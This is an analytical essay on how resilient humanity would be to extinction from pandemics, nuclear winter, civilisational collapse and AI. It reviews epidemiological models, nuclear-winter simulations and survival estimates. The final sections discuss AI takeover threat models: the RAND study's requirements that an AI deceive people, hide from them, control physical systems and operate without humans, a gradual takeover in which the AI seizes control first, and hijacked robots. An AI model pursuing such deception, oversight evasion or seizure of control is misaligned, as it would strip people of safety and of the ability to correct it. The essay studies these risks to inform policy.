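Distance alone may delay an epidemic without making it smaller. Researchers modelled respiratory disease in small-scale societies, using data on how people there travelled and met, and predicted that about 80% of people would eventually catch it. More remote communities fared no better, because their members travelled often and lived close together. The University of Utah reports that when a disease did arrive, small, isolated villages had the largest outbreaks for their size. Cutting off travel to the market town slowed the spread but hardly changed the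 final number of infections.

A disease can spread widely without killing many people. Fernandez reports for the University of California, Santa Barbara, that only three people died of COVID-19 among the Tsimane and Moseten, two Indigenous peoples of the Bolivian Amazon. The researchers had feared far worse and credit a strong immune response. Some teams in the 2022 tournament expected uncontacted peoples to survive a pandemic, and this evidence supports that expectation only as long as those peoples stay uncontacted.

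### Why disease seldom kills off its host

A disease persists only while each infected animal infects, on average, at least one other. Suppose each infected animal at first infects three others. If contacts fall in proportion to the number of animals, then once more than two-thirds of the population is dead or immune, each infected animal infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak shrinks. In the simplest models, a disease that has only one host species and spreads this way always dies out before the host does.

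Some hosts also escape by luck. In the standard model of a single epidemic, where everyone mixes at random and nobody changes their behaviour, the share of people who eventually catch the disease, z, satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−Rz),

where R is the number of people each case infects at the start. If R is 2, about 20% of people never catch it. If R is 4, about 2% escape, which would be 160 million people today. The model ignores later outbreaks among those who escaped, and real communities do not mix at random, so these figures are only illustrative.

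Hosts differ in susceptibility too, as older and younger people did in 1918, and an outbreak removes the most susceptible first. A strain that kills quickly may also have less time to spread, which can favour milder strains, but this tendency is weak and slow. Smallpox stayed deadly in Europe for many centuries, and plague could kill people without losing its main hosts, rodents.

In 2005 the ecologists Francisco de Castro and Benjamin Bolker reviewed how diseases cause extinctions. In field studies, researchers most often cited two reasons: the host population was already small, or another species sustained the disease while the host declined. A small population can die out by chance before the outbreak fades. When another species carries the disease, becoming sparse no longer protects the host, because the disease can persist without it.

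The rats of Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, are an unusually clear example of extinction linked to disease. Two native species were abundant until ships brought black rats around 1900, and both disappeared within a few years. DNA from museum specimens later revealed a blood parasite in native rats collected after the black rats arrived, but not in the few collected earlier. The native rats lived only on this island, so no population elsewhere could replace them, and the black rats could carry the parasite while the native rats died.

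Chytrid fungus, which infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians, has done much more damage. Some species carry it without much harm, while others collapse. In 2019 the ecologist Ben Scheele and his colleagues linked it to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, 90 of which they presumed extinct. Other researchers questioned the evidence for many of those cases, but few doubt that the fungus has driven some species extinct. It is the main reason to distrust the rule that a disease always fades before it wipes out its host.

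In 2006 Katherine Smith, Dov Sax and Kevin Lafferty reviewed 833 plant and animal extinctions since 1500 and found that disease had contributed to fewer than 4% of them, and to fewer than 8% of the cases in which a species was critically endangered. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a figure of 3.7% for extinctions between 1500 and 2008. These figures could be underestimates, because biologists rarely examined the last members of a species for disease, especially in earlier centuries. However, they include extinctions to which disease only contributed, which is much less than causing an extinction alone.

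Humans share some diseases with other animals, so those diseases can persist even when few people are left to infect. Plague kept returning to Europe for three centuries after the Black Death. But humans are far more numerous than most species that disease has driven extinct, and they live in far more places than the Christmas Island rats did. They would lose much of that advantage if something else had already killed most of them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins therefore consider a natural pandemic very unlikely to be the main cause of human extinction, and they know of no credible account of how it could be. They think it could contribute alongside other disasters.

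### Whether past epidemics are a guide to future ones

In 2018 David Manheim, who studies large-scale risks, challenged analysts who were confident that extreme natural pandemics are rare. Their evidence was that the historical record contains almost none. Manheim objected that the record is subject to selection effects and that the risk has changed, since people now live closer together, travel more and disturb more wild habitats.

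Kenny, in *Are We Entering a New Age of Pandemics?*, notes that even early farming supported populations ten or twenty times as dense as those of nomadic groups. For most of the 200,000 years that humans have survived, they therefore lived in populations too sparse to sustain many of the diseases of crowded societies. Recent changes in how people live and travel have been faster. *Infectious disease in an era of global change* reports that the number of airline flights doubled after 2000, and that since 2007 more people have lived in cities than in the countryside.

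Slow travel once helped keep diseases from crossing oceans, but today an infected passenger can cross one before feeling ill. In *Transoceanic pathogen transfer in the age of sail and steam*, Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith (2024) modelled how the length of a voyage and the number of susceptible people on board affected whether a disease crossed the ocean. On a small ship, an infection could run out of new hosts before the ship reached port.

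If the relevant record begins with mass air travel, about 70 years ago, it is about as short as the record for nuclear weapons and sets almost no limit on the risk. Manheim's argument makes the risk more uncertain, but anyone who estimates that it is high still has to explain how a natural disease would kill nearly everybody.

Some modern conditions also reduce the danger from epidemics. Big Think's *Increased air travel may decrease the chances of a global pandemic* describes a study, mostly by Oxford academics, in which frequent travel exposes people to many mild strains and leaves them partly immune to related dangerous ones. The researchers suggest this may be one reason the world went a century without another pandemic as severe as the one in 1918. This immunity would not help against a disease unrelated to anything in circulation. Sanitation, vaccines and medical care probably matter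 more. In the United States, the death rate from infectious disease fell by about 90% during the twentieth century.

James Fodor, a critic of Ord's *The Precipice*, asks whether any disease could kill everyone, whereas Manheim was mainly concerned with disasters that kill tens or hundreds of millions. Fodor takes about 7,000 people as the smallest viable population, so a pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity, directly or indirectly. The deadliest known disease that passes readily between people kills about 90% of those who catch it, and 90% mortality worldwide would still leave 800 million alive. Fodor also argues that biological traits trade off against one another, so a pathogen that became more lethal might well become worse at spreading. He thinks famine among the survivors is unlikely because each would have more stored food.

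He gives a 1% chance that an extinction-level pathogen is biologically possible. If it is, he gives a 10% chance that someone could make it within a century, a 20% chance that someone would make and release it, and a 10% chance each that public health measures and medicine would fail to stop it:

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000002, or 2 in a million.

Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is 1 in 30, more than 10,000 times as high as Fodor's. Fodor says that nobody should take his numbers very seriously, and the first factor is especially hard to defend. The worst natural disease is weak evidence about the worst possible one, because natural selection favours pathogens that spread but does not favour killing everybody. His last two factors are also difficult to judge separately from the first. A pathogen that could cause extinction would have to be very hard to contain, so the average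 success of public health against ordinary diseases is a poor guide. These objections could raise his estimate a great deal, but they do not justify 1 in 30. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins contrast Ord's figure with an assessment by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who called the chance of extinction from an engineered agent extremely low without ruling it out.

Most of the published replies to Fodor dealt with his parallel estimate of 0.05% for AI. An AI safety researcher who replied put the risk at about 1% using Fodor's own four steps, and at about 8% in a version where many AI systems seize power together. They differed most on the last step, which is the chance that an AI that had already taken power would cause extinction or keep humanity down permanently. Fodor put this at 10% and the researcher at 99%. A disease that has infected most of the world still runs out of hosts, but Fodor's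 reason for hope in the AI case was that the AI's goals might change.

### Natural protections and deliberate release

Forecasters have generally expected engineered pandemics to leave fewer survivors than natural ones. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. Respondents gave natural pandemics a 5% chance of killing a billion people by 2100 and a 0.05% chance of causing extinction, a ratio of 1 in 100. They gave engineered pandemics 10% and 2%, a ratio of 1 in 5. The superforecasters of 2022 gave much lower ratios, but their ratio for engineered pathogens was still about seven times their ratio for natural ones. Both sets of forecasts include laboratory accidents in the engineered category, so they do not isolate the effect of hostile intent.

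Several of the protections in the historical record depend on no one directing the outbreak. A natural outbreak starts by accident in one place, and chance plays a large part in which communities it misses. When it fades for lack of hosts, no one restarts it. Any evolutionary pressure towards milder strains also exists only because killing hosts gives a pathogen no reproductive advantage. Someone who wanted to kill everyone would have reasons to interfere with all of these protections, but wanting to do so is far from being able to, and Fodor doubts that any group has had both the desire and the means.

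Other protections would remain even if an epidemic were deliberate. The disease would take time to spread over long distances, and a community with no outside contact would have no ordinary way to catch it. People would still differ in age, health, past infections and genes. Doctors and governments would respond, and Fodor points out that success in a single country could be enough to prevent extinction.

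It is hard to say how much isolation and immune differences would help against a deliberately released pathogen. American Samoa's quarantine kept out ships whose captains were not determined to break it, and ordinary trade brought disease to Iceland despite its isolation. Immune differences saved many people from diseases that no one had selected to overcome those differences. The best-supported hope against a deliberate release is probably a community that closes itself off early, can feed itself and stays closed for as long as the danger lasts. American Samoa did this in 1918 because its governor had advance warning and the islanders could grow and catch much of their own food.

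## Computer models of nuclear winter and who would survive it

Smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war might block enough sunlight to cool the whole planet for years, which scientists call a nuclear winter. Crops could then fail in countries far from any explosion, and those countries could not protect themselves by closing their borders, as American Samoa did against influenza. Nobody has observed a nuclear winter, so estimates of how many people would survive one come from computer models.

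### From burning cities to famine

In the models, nuclear explosions set cities on fire. If enough material burns close together, the fires can merge into a firestorm, a single huge blaze whose rising air carries smoke many kilometres up. Soot in the smoke absorbs sunlight. Rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) explains that soot can last for years in the layer above, the stratosphere, and spread around the world, because there is no rain and little vertical mixing there. Less sunlight then reaches the ground, so the land cools, rainfall declines and harvests shrink.

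Scientists have seen parts of this chain on a smaller scale. After the Indonesian volcano Tambora erupted in 1815, crops failed as far away as New England. Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 rose into the stratosphere as sunlight heated it, and stayed there for months. But that smoke contained at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot. The largest scenario in recent famine research assumes 150 million tonnes, roughly 7,500 times as much.

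The early steps in the models depend mostly on assumptions. A modeller must choose how many weapons explode and where, how much of each city burns, how much soot the fires make and how high it rises. The US Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review this research. Their committee, which did no modelling of its own, found that uncertainty grows with every step and is greatest for the fires and their smoke and for how people would respond. Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the only cities ever attacked with nuclear weapons, provide little evidence because it is unclear whether their fires affected the global climate.

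### How many people the remaining farms could feed

In 2022 Lili Xia of Rutgers University and her colleagues modeled how soot from a nuclear war could cause famine. They used a climate model to calculate how six assumed amounts of soot would change temperature, rain and sunlight. They entered the results into a model of four major crops (maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat) and a model of ocean fisheries. Assuming that people would eat all stored food in the first year, they calculated how many people each country could keep alive through the second year on 1,911 kilocalories a day each if everyone else got no food.

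| Soot (millions of tonnes) | Weapons used | Deaths from the explosions | People without food after two years | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
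| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

The first five scenarios are wars between India and Pakistan. In the last, Russia fights the United States and its allies, with attacks on China as well. The shares are of the 2010 population of the countries studied, which was 6.7 billion.

In the smallest scenario, farmland cools by up to 1.5°C and the four crops provide 7% fewer calories, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. In the largest scenario, farmland cools by up to 14.8°C and the crops provide about 90% fewer calories by the third or fourth year. Firstpost's *What happens if nuclear war strikes* describes a similar result from a separate Penn State crop model, in which global maize yields fall by up to 80%.

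In the largest scenario, available food falls by about 99% in the United States, Russia and China but by 65% in India. Australia could still feed its people because, in the model, spring wheat grows there about as well as before, or better.

The death tolls are for a world in which countries stop trading food and people eat half of the grain now fed to animals. Using and sharing food better would save many lives in the middle scenarios. If people ate all of the animal feed, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. Such measures would help much less in the largest scenario. Eating all the food that households normally throw away, for example, would reduce the number of people without food from 5.3 billion to 5.1 billion.

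Xia and colleagues left out some things that would save people, such as greenhouses, hardier crops and unusual foods. They also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination, and crop damage from the extra ultraviolet light that a depleted ozone layer would let through. That light would harm people too, though on a far smaller scale than famine. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of additional deaths from ultraviolet exposure.

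If 5.3 billion of 6.7 billion people starve, the remaining farms and fisheries can still feed almost 1.4 billion. Xia and colleagues did not subtract the people killed by the explosions before calculating how many would starve, so some deaths may be counted twice. Even if nobody was counted twice, about a billion people survive the second year.

### The dispute over how high the soot would rise

All of these figures come from models that start with soot already high in the atmosphere, and scientists disagree about how much would get there. In 2007 Brian Toon, Alan Robock and their colleagues estimated that a war in which India and Pakistan each suffered 50 Hiroshima-sized explosions would produce about 5 million tonnes of soot, which cooled the world by 1.25°C in their climate model. They assumed that each explosion would burn as large an area as the one at Hiroshima, and that cities contain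 about 11 tonnes of flammable material per inhabitant.

Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, published a very different result in 2018. They simulated the fires themselves, using the buildings and vegetation of an American suburb. The fires made 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but only 0.20–0.24 million tonnes (about 6%) rose above 12 kilometres, roughly the height where weather stops. That amount had no statistically significant effect on the climate. When the team put 5 million tonnes directly into the upper atmosphere of its climate model, the simulated world cooled by up to 2°C. The two groups therefore largely agree about what high-altitude soot would do. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) attributes their opposite conclusions to their assumptions about the soot and the type of fire.

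Robock and his colleagues objected that Reisner's team at Los Alamos had simulated too little fuel and too much wind, stopped the simulation too early (after 40 minutes), and left out clouds. Water vapour releases heat as it condenses into clouds, and this heat pushes smoke higher. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, Reisner's team reported new simulations with a range of fuel loads and argued that the simulated winds were light enough for a firestorm to form, but accepted that the effect of clouds needed more work. In 2022 Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps simulated plumes with and without moisture. The moist plumes rose much higher, and Tarshish and Romps concluded that researchers should not use dry simulations to study how high firestorms lift smoke.

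This is a serious problem for the reassuring result, but only if firestorms form. According to a reader's comment on *A non alarmist model of nuclear winter*, the Los Alamos team found firestorms highly unlikely even with a great deal of fuel. The same reader says a third group, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, studied only what would happen to the soot if firestorms formed, not how likely they are. The Los Alamos work considered only small weapons like the one used on Hiroshima, so it cannot rule out a nuclear winter after a war between Russia and the United States.

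The National Academies left the dispute unresolved and recommended that modelling groups run the same scenarios and compare results. The committee suggested a smaller major war than the one Xia and colleagues used, with 2,000 warheads instead of 4,400, because countries would probably use only about half their weapons. Reducing the soot in proportion would give about 68 million tonnes, or less if many warheads hit targets outside cities.

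Newer simulations differ on how long the soot would last. In *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025) simulated the release of 12–24 million tonnes of soot in a Canadian climate model. More than two-thirds of the soot was gone within a year, compared with less than a third in earlier studies. Global cooling in years 6 to 15 was only about 0.2–0.6°C, and in the 12-million-tonne case the world was briefly warmer than normal in the first summer. Their model represents the stratosphere coarsely, which may be one reason the soot disappeared so quickly.

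The University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* reports a harsher result from a British model, in which the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1°C in the first year, Russia cooled by about 5°C, and the effects lasted about six years. The underlying study, *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe*, assumed that 5 million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere, so it is not evidence that this much would get there.

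A forecaster interested in extinction does not have to decide who is right, because both groups' findings imply that many people would survive. Robock and Toon's group estimates about a billion survivors even in the largest scenario in the table. If the Los Alamos team is right, famine after a regional war would be limited and billions more people would survive.

### Islands and food that needs little sunlight

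Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two New Zealand researchers, looked for places where an organised society might continue through a nuclear winter. They identified islands that could still feed themselves in a severe one, then compared them on other measures of resilience. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu did best. The surrounding ocean moderates the cooling, and several of these countries produce far more food than they need.

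Boyd and Wilson studied New Zealand in detail and found weaknesses in its energy supply and in its ability to manufacture essential parts, so a sudden end to trade could cause its society to break down even with enough food. Xia and colleagues also expect hungry refugees to travel to Australia and New Zealand. These problems threaten modern society more than they threaten people's survival.

David Denkenberger, who directs the research group ALLFED, has worked with colleagues on ways to feed people when ordinary farming fails, using what *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* calls resilient foods. Some need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, sugar made from wood fibre, and protein from bacteria that live on natural gas. Others, such as seaweed and cold-tolerant crops, need less light or warmth than most crops.

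Nobody has produced these foods at anything near the necessary scale during a disaster, and the same article recommends pilot field trials in simulated nuclear winter conditions. The main difficulty is speed. Xia and colleagues think it would be hard to make all the changes in time to affect food supplies in the second year, by which time stored food would be gone. Billions of lives could therefore depend on resilient foods, but the survival of the species probably does not, because a few thousand people could live through a nuclear winter on the remaining fish and crops.

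### From collapse to extinction

Survivors of the first famine could still die out later if civilisation collapsed. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez asked whether a collapse would lead to extinction within about a generation. She defined collapse as a worldwide failure of government, industrial farming, water, power and other critical systems, lasting more than six months.

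| People killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | No major damage to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | As above, perhaps with biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even without a nuclear winter or ruined infrastructure.

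Part of her argument is that a smaller population has more supplies per person. Four billion survivors would use up the world's leftover food within about a year, and she expects them to fight over it until the population had fallen to what the remaining resources could support. For 800,000 people, the same stocks would last for decades or centuries if nothing spoiled. Even with spoilage, she thinks they would have more than a decade to learn to farm, fish and hunt. Between one and two billion people live by small-scale farming today, so many of the survivors would already know how to do it.

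The record of stranded explorers is less encouraging. More than 100 men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where the local Inuit lived well because they knew how to hunt. Rodriguez replies that survivors of a collapse would have knives, lighters, fishing rods and libraries. She searched a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that would have saved several such expeditions and found nearly all of it, or a close substitute. But reading about a skill is a poor replacement for practising it, and many people would probably die while learning.

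Radiation seems unlikely to kill all the survivors. Rodriguez starts from a Cold War estimate that a 10,000-megaton war would cover 30% of the Northern Hemisphere's land with lethal fallout. Today's American and Russian arsenals total about a quarter of that megatonnage, which suggests lethal fallout over up to 7.5% of the hemisphere's land. Much of the world's population might live in the affected area, but most of the world's land, including nearly all of the Southern Hemisphere, would escape lethal doses.

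Her argument about dispersal uses the same calculation as the earlier example of a hundred isolated bands. If n independent groups each have a probability p of dying out, the chance that all of them do is pⁿ. The table applies this formula to 800,000 survivors.

| Group size | Number of groups | If each has a 99% chance of dying out | If each has a 90% chance | If each has an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
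| 1,000 | 800 | 1 in 3,000 | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 10,000 | 80 | 45% | 1 in 5,000 | Almost zero |
| 100,000 | 8 | 92% | 43% | 17% |

Small groups look safer here only because the columns give every group the same chance of dying out, whatever its size. But a band of ten is much more fragile than a town of 10,000, and most bands would eventually have to find others so that their children had enough partners. Rodriguez calculates that if the 800,000 survivors lived in bands of ten, spread evenly over the world's land, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. They would not have to travel far, but they might avoid one another out of fear of violence or disease.

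The assumption of independence matters most. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of a shock that kills every group at once. The chance of extinction is then

0.01 + 0.99 × pⁿ,

which can never fall below 1%, however many groups there are. With 800 groups that each have a 99% chance of dying out, this shock would raise the risk of extinction from 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 100. Rodriguez recognises that a nuclear winter would affect all the groups to some degree, and that her calculation understates the risk if their fates are linked. She is especially worried about a disaster that leaves people alive in only one region, such as part of Australia, where a single further shock could reach everyone.

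She calls her analysis a first step, and she spent only a few hours on most of the questions. But her broad conclusion does not depend on much precision, because extinction in her second case would require almost all of 800 million people, in many different places, to die.

### What the models can support

The largest scenario that Xia and colleagues studied leaves more survivors than Rodriguez's second case. Something else would have to kill all but one in 200,000 of the remaining billion to cause extinction as the 2022 tournament defined it. These results strongly support a resilience prior about nuclear war. The superforecasters' medians implied that about one in 54 nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, and nothing in these models suggests that this share is too low. The same evidence is one reason some analysts doubt that an AI could cause extinction with nuclear weapons alone.

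But this forecast comes from simulations, which nobody can check against an observed nuclear winter. A war could also produce more than 150 million tonnes of soot. Cheung and colleagues cite a 1990 estimate that a full-scale war between the Cold War alliances could have produced 20–290 million tonnes, and arsenals could grow again. Still, the simulations would need very large errors, all understating the harm, for there to be no survivors instead of a billion.

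Like the genetic bottlenecks, the models are a less useful guide to a lasting danger. Each model simulates one war, after which the soot settles and the climate slowly recovers. Survivors in Rodriguez's second and third cases must get through at most about ten years of cold before they can farm normally again. She set aside the possibility of a second catastrophe. If the cold lasted for a century, or a new disaster came every few years, leftover supplies would run out and far fewer groups would survive.

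The models also don't include anyone trying to stop the survivors from recovering. Rodriguez considers attacks only by other survivors, and doubts that people who could barely feed themselves could use weapons of mass destruction against small groups all over the world. Anyone who tried might also poison the land they lived on. Neither obstacle would necessarily stop an AI that still had working factories and aircraft and did not need to eat.

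## Scenario analysis of AI as the cause of extinction

People who doubt that AI could kill everyone often ask how it would do so. In May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND tried to answer them in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the most direct test so far of the resilience prior against AI. They used scenario analysis, working through specific ways a disaster could happen and asking whether anyone would survive. This method suits an unprecedented danger because it doesn't require a base rate.

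### What the RAND team tested

In Scientific American, Vermeer states the team's hypothesis as "No scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat". This is a strong form of the resilience prior because it covers any tools an AI might have. A single counterexample would refute it, but because of the word "conclusively", a scenario that only might kill everyone would not count.

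The three researchers, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, began as sceptics about AI extinction. They also doubted that forecasts like those from the 2022 tournament were much use to policymakers, so they asked whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Mass death and the collapse of society did not count as extinction. Their question therefore mostly concerned the last factor in the three-part formula, the chance that nobody survives.

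A RAND study examined nuclear war, pandemics and changes to the climate. On nuclear war, it found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). Even an AI that could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors, because people are too numerous and spread out to target them all and much farmland would escape the fallout. Nuclear winter models also suggest that some people would survive.

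The team considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. In Vermeer's example, a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 survivors, but the researchers thought an engineered pandemic could probably kill an even larger share. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves once they understood the danger, because an AI would have to reach them some other way. The team could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario, but could not rule it out.

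Some arithmetic shows why isolation matters so much. If a share s of eight billion people never catch the disease, and it kills a share L of those who do, the number of survivors is

8 billion × [s + (1 − s)(1 − L)].

If L, the share of non-isolated people who die, is 99.99% and nobody is isolated, 800,000 people survive. If one person in 1,000 stays isolated, 8.8 million survive, and raising L to 100% reduces that number only to 8 million.

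Isolation would not protect people from a sufficiently extreme change in the climate. The researchers did not think ordinary global warming could cause extinction, even if AI sped it up, because people could move, to the poles if necessary. But they concluded that deliberately changing the climate on a much larger scale could in principle leave nowhere habitable, which they called "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis".

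This was only a potential falsification of the hypothesis because the team could not say what AI would contribute. The hypothesis was about AI, but the danger they had identified comes as much from deliberate human action. The hypothesis therefore survived in a weaker form. The team had started from the view that humans are too numerous and dispersed for any tool to wipe out, but found one scenario in which numbers and dispersal would be no defence and another in which they might fail.

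The researchers also acknowledged that a capable adversary might combine several methods, and that the survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next, including natural ones. The added danger depends on whether the same people would survive each disaster. If two disasters each killed all but one person in 10,000, and surviving one did not affect the chance of surviving the other, only about 80 people would be left. But if the same remote valleys and islands escaped both, most of the 800,000 survivors of the first would also survive the second.

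### The four capabilities

The team identified four things an AI would need to cause extinction and concluded that it would fail if it lacked any one of them.

| Capability | Why the team thought it necessary |
|---|---|
| An objective of causing extinction | None of the three scenarios would go that far by accident. |
| Control of key physical systems | The AI would have to act through machines, infrastructure or people. |
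| The ability to persuade people and hide from them | It would need human help, and people who discovered the plan early could stop it. |
| The ability to continue without humans | It would have to go on acting against survivors after society had collapsed. |

The study's best new argument for resilience is that an AI causing extinction would have to keep operating without humans. An AI depends on people for electricity, data centres and repairs. A disaster that killed most people would probably shut the AI down before it had reached the rest. Humanity would then survive if some people outlasted the machines, even without an impregnable refuge.

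Hiding a threat could undermine humanity's ability to learn about it and respond, which ÓhÉigeartaigh counts as one of its protections. The isolated communities in the pandemic scenario would need that ability because they would have to know about the disease before it arrived.

Four requirements sound like strong protection, but that depends on whether an AI could acquire them separately. Leave the objective aside and suppose a forecaster gives each of the other three a 30% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.3³, or 2.7%. Suppose instead that there is a 25% chance of a general advance in AI, which would make each capability 90% likely, and that without the advance each is only 10% likely. Each still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance of all three is now

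0.25 × 0.9³ + 0.75 × 0.1³ ≈ 18%.

The second case seems more realistic, since better planning would help an AI to deceive people, run machines and manage without human staff.

Unlike the other three, an objective of causing extinction does not automatically come with greater ability. Vermeer nevertheless thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. It is also doubtful that the objective is always necessary. The RAND team found it necessary in the three scenarios they chose, but none of these covers an AI that kills people as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

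Current AI systems do not have all four. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report judged existing systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. They would first need to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios also notes recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, so the gap may be narrowing. Robots could narrow it further. Researchers at RAND have warned that if robots become widespread, a single software update might put millions of them under the control of a hostile AI.

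### The argument that control comes first

A month after the study appeared, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise public awareness of these dangers, replied that the RAND team had asked the wrong question. It argued that people who seize power usually show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless, and seldom kill everyone they mean to rule. As an example, it cited the Netherlands, which surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the country's population of nine million.

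On this view, an AI would first take control, perhaps with few deaths, by spreading persuasive stories or paying people to work for it. It could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time, so the difficulty of killing eight billion people quickly would hardly matter. If an AI in permanent control kept deaths far enough above births to shrink the population by 2% a year, the population would fall from eight billion to below 5,000 in about 700 years, without any single event that met the 2022 tournament's definition of a catastrophe.

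This argument weakens two of the four requirements. An AI that rules over living people does not need to be able to operate without them at the start, because they can keep the power stations running while it builds replacements for them. It also does not need to intend extinction at the start, because it could acquire that objective later. It would still need to persuade or deceive people and to control physical systems, at least until it had gained power over them.

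In the Rotterdam example, however, Germany had already invaded with a large army, and the bombing worked because that army could occupy the country afterwards. An AI would need its own soldiers or robots. The Dutch also had reason to expect that most of them would survive the occupation, whereas people who believed an AI meant to kill them all would have little to gain by surrendering. On the other hand, foreign armies helped free the Netherlands five years later, and there would be no foreign armies left if an AI controlled the whole world.

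Some earlier work also treats takeover as more likely than extinction. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected past events that might be comparable to either outcome and derived a prior for each. His estimate of the expected degree of AI control over the world was far higher than his estimate of the chance of human extinction. He describes the exercise as rough and dependent on subjective choices, and it is subject to all the difficulties of choosing a reference class. It still supports forecasting the two outcomes separately.

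The Observatory's other main criticism was that the RAND team had examined only three known threats and given no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to them. The group said the researchers had, in effect, tried to predict the plans of something much smarter than themselves. It also thought the team had not taken its own findings seriously enough. The team had rated two of the three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons as serious risks, and discounted them only because a nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.

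The two sides also drew different conclusions about policy. Vermeer argued against halting AI development, because people value its benefits and extinction is highly uncertain. He recommended AI safety research, smaller nuclear arsenals and better pandemic surveillance. The Observatory called a "wait and see" approach irresponsible. Human resilience does not settle this disagreement, because preventing a disaster that left a billion survivors would still be a very good reason to act early.

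### Objections to the reply

One reader who commented on the Observatory's reply said that it needed a concrete example. The reader argued that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, so critics who thought the RAND list too short should name a method that it had missed. Vermeer and Heitzenrater similarly argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that a superintelligence would still be subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics.

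It is fair to ask for an example of how AI could cause extinction, but failing to find one is weak evidence of safety. An analyst in 1930 who listed every known way to destroy a city would have missed nuclear weapons, which existed 15 years later. Physical limits aren't very reassuring either, because killing all humans may require far less than physics allows. However, nuclear weapons also support the RAND team's position, because they were an enormous and unforeseen increase in destructive power and, by the team's assessment, they still fall short of causing extinction.

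The same reader objected that losing control would not make it easier to wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons, and that the Observatory had changed the subject from extinction to takeover. The RAND team had deliberately chosen its narrow question. A defender of the reply answered that whoever has sovereignty over a population can, by definition, do anything to it, and that past genocides had needed little technology.

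That definition leaves out the difficulty of finding everyone. An AI could be powerful enough to stop anyone from switching it off and still be unable to do this. Governments claim sovereignty over uncontacted peoples whom they barely control, and many genocides have left survivors, some of whom escaped across a border. But if an AI ruled every country, nobody could escape it by crossing a border, and it could spend centuries extending its reach. The commenter's objection is therefore strongest just after a takeover and weakens as the AI's rule continues.

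The same commenter did agree with the Observatory that the RAND team had probably overestimated how much further robots needed to develop. Another reader suggested asking sceptics for the largest number of people an AI could kill. This question is useful because anyone who answers "seven billion" has to explain what would protect the remaining billion and whether that protection would last.

RAND researchers have since paid more attention to takeover. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) treats loss of control as a class of risk that needs its own emergency plans. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what governments could do about a rogue AI that had already spread worldwide. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* responds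 to the more optimistic RAND work on safeguards, and points out that defences able to stop a hostile superintelligence would also protect against people who misused one.

### From control to extinction

In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance of human extinction if misaligned AI takes over. Most of that risk, about 15 percentage points, comes from industrial expansion after the takeover. About 4 points come from AI systems whose goals include killing people, and roughly 5 from the struggle for power itself.

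Greenblatt thinks a weaker AI might kill more people during a takeover than a stronger one, because it would have more trouble ensuring victory any other way. It might also keep killing afterwards if humans remained a slight threat. But an AI that still needed human allies would have a reason to spare people for a while.

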